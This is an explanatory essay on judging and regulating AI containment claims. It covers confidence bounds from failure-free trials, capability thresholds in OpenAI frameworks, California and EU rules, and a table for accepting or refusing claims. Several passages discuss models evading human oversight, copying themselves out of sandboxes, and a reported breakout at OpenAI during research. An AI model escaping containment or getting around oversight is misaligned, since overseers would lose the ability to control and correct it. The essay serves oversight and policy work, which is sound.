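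Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect go further and say that numbers dangerously tempt people to deceive themselves. The two researchers answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a calculation is useful even when it shows that the evidence is weak. They want every claim to include its confidence level. After 300 clean trials, an operator can have 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only 26 per cent confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent and 3 per cent confidence that it is below 0.01 per cent. Quoting the lowest rate without its confidence level would mislead people.

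AI researchers have had the same argument. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk limits to decide which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, then base decisions mainly on those abilities.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also bases its requirements on a model's abilities. Models with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and models with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. "Sufficiently minimize" leaves room for judgement, so an outsider can't easily tell when the company has broken the rule.

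In late 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability. It suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, that outsiders can't verify the company's figures, and that the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits. The proposal would also measure the model's ability rather than the probability that it escapes.

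The opponents are right that no test could support a claim of one in a billion. Testers can check claims between one in a hundred and one in a million, so a regulator has little reason to accept a vaguer promise in that range. Even a tested figure applies only to the attacker named in the claim.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The Act doesn't specify how strong a sandbox has to be.

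The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from attack. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, much as in a design basis threat. The code also includes sandboxes among its protections against insiders, and counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider. The code comes closest to a legal standard for containment, but it sets no failure rate.

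OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company follows both sets of rules. It applies to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight. A model still in training may fall outside it, though OpenAI's July breakout happened during research.

### Accepting or refusing a claim

With existing methods, a regulator could already judge a containment claim for a particular model on a particular system.

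| Part of the claim | Evidence for accepting it | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary | The model, the number of copies, and their time, tools and knowledge of the defences | The testers used a weaker model than the one inside |
| The ways out | A list of every connection and what it can carry, checked on the machines in use | Inspectors find a connection that isn't on the list |
| The tests | Many different attacks, all unsuccessful, by attackers who found most of the planted flaws | The operator claims a rate below 3/*n* with nothing else to support it |
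| Any proofs | A machine-checked proof, with evidence that each assumption is true of this hardware | The claim depends on an assumption that nobody has checked |
| After approval | Live monitoring, a stop that works in tests, and a date for review | The approval is permanent or carries over to the next model |

An operator who claims airtight containment has to rely on proofs, because *n* tests without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 3/*n*, which never reaches zero. The regulator would also need people who can enter the data centre and run their own attacks. METR and Redwood had some such access at OpenAI, but the company could decide what the public learned from their review.

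Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Requiring companies to report how many runs they made and how many went wrong would be an easy start. Regulators could then begin to estimate how often real boundaries fail, which they can't learn from testing a copy.
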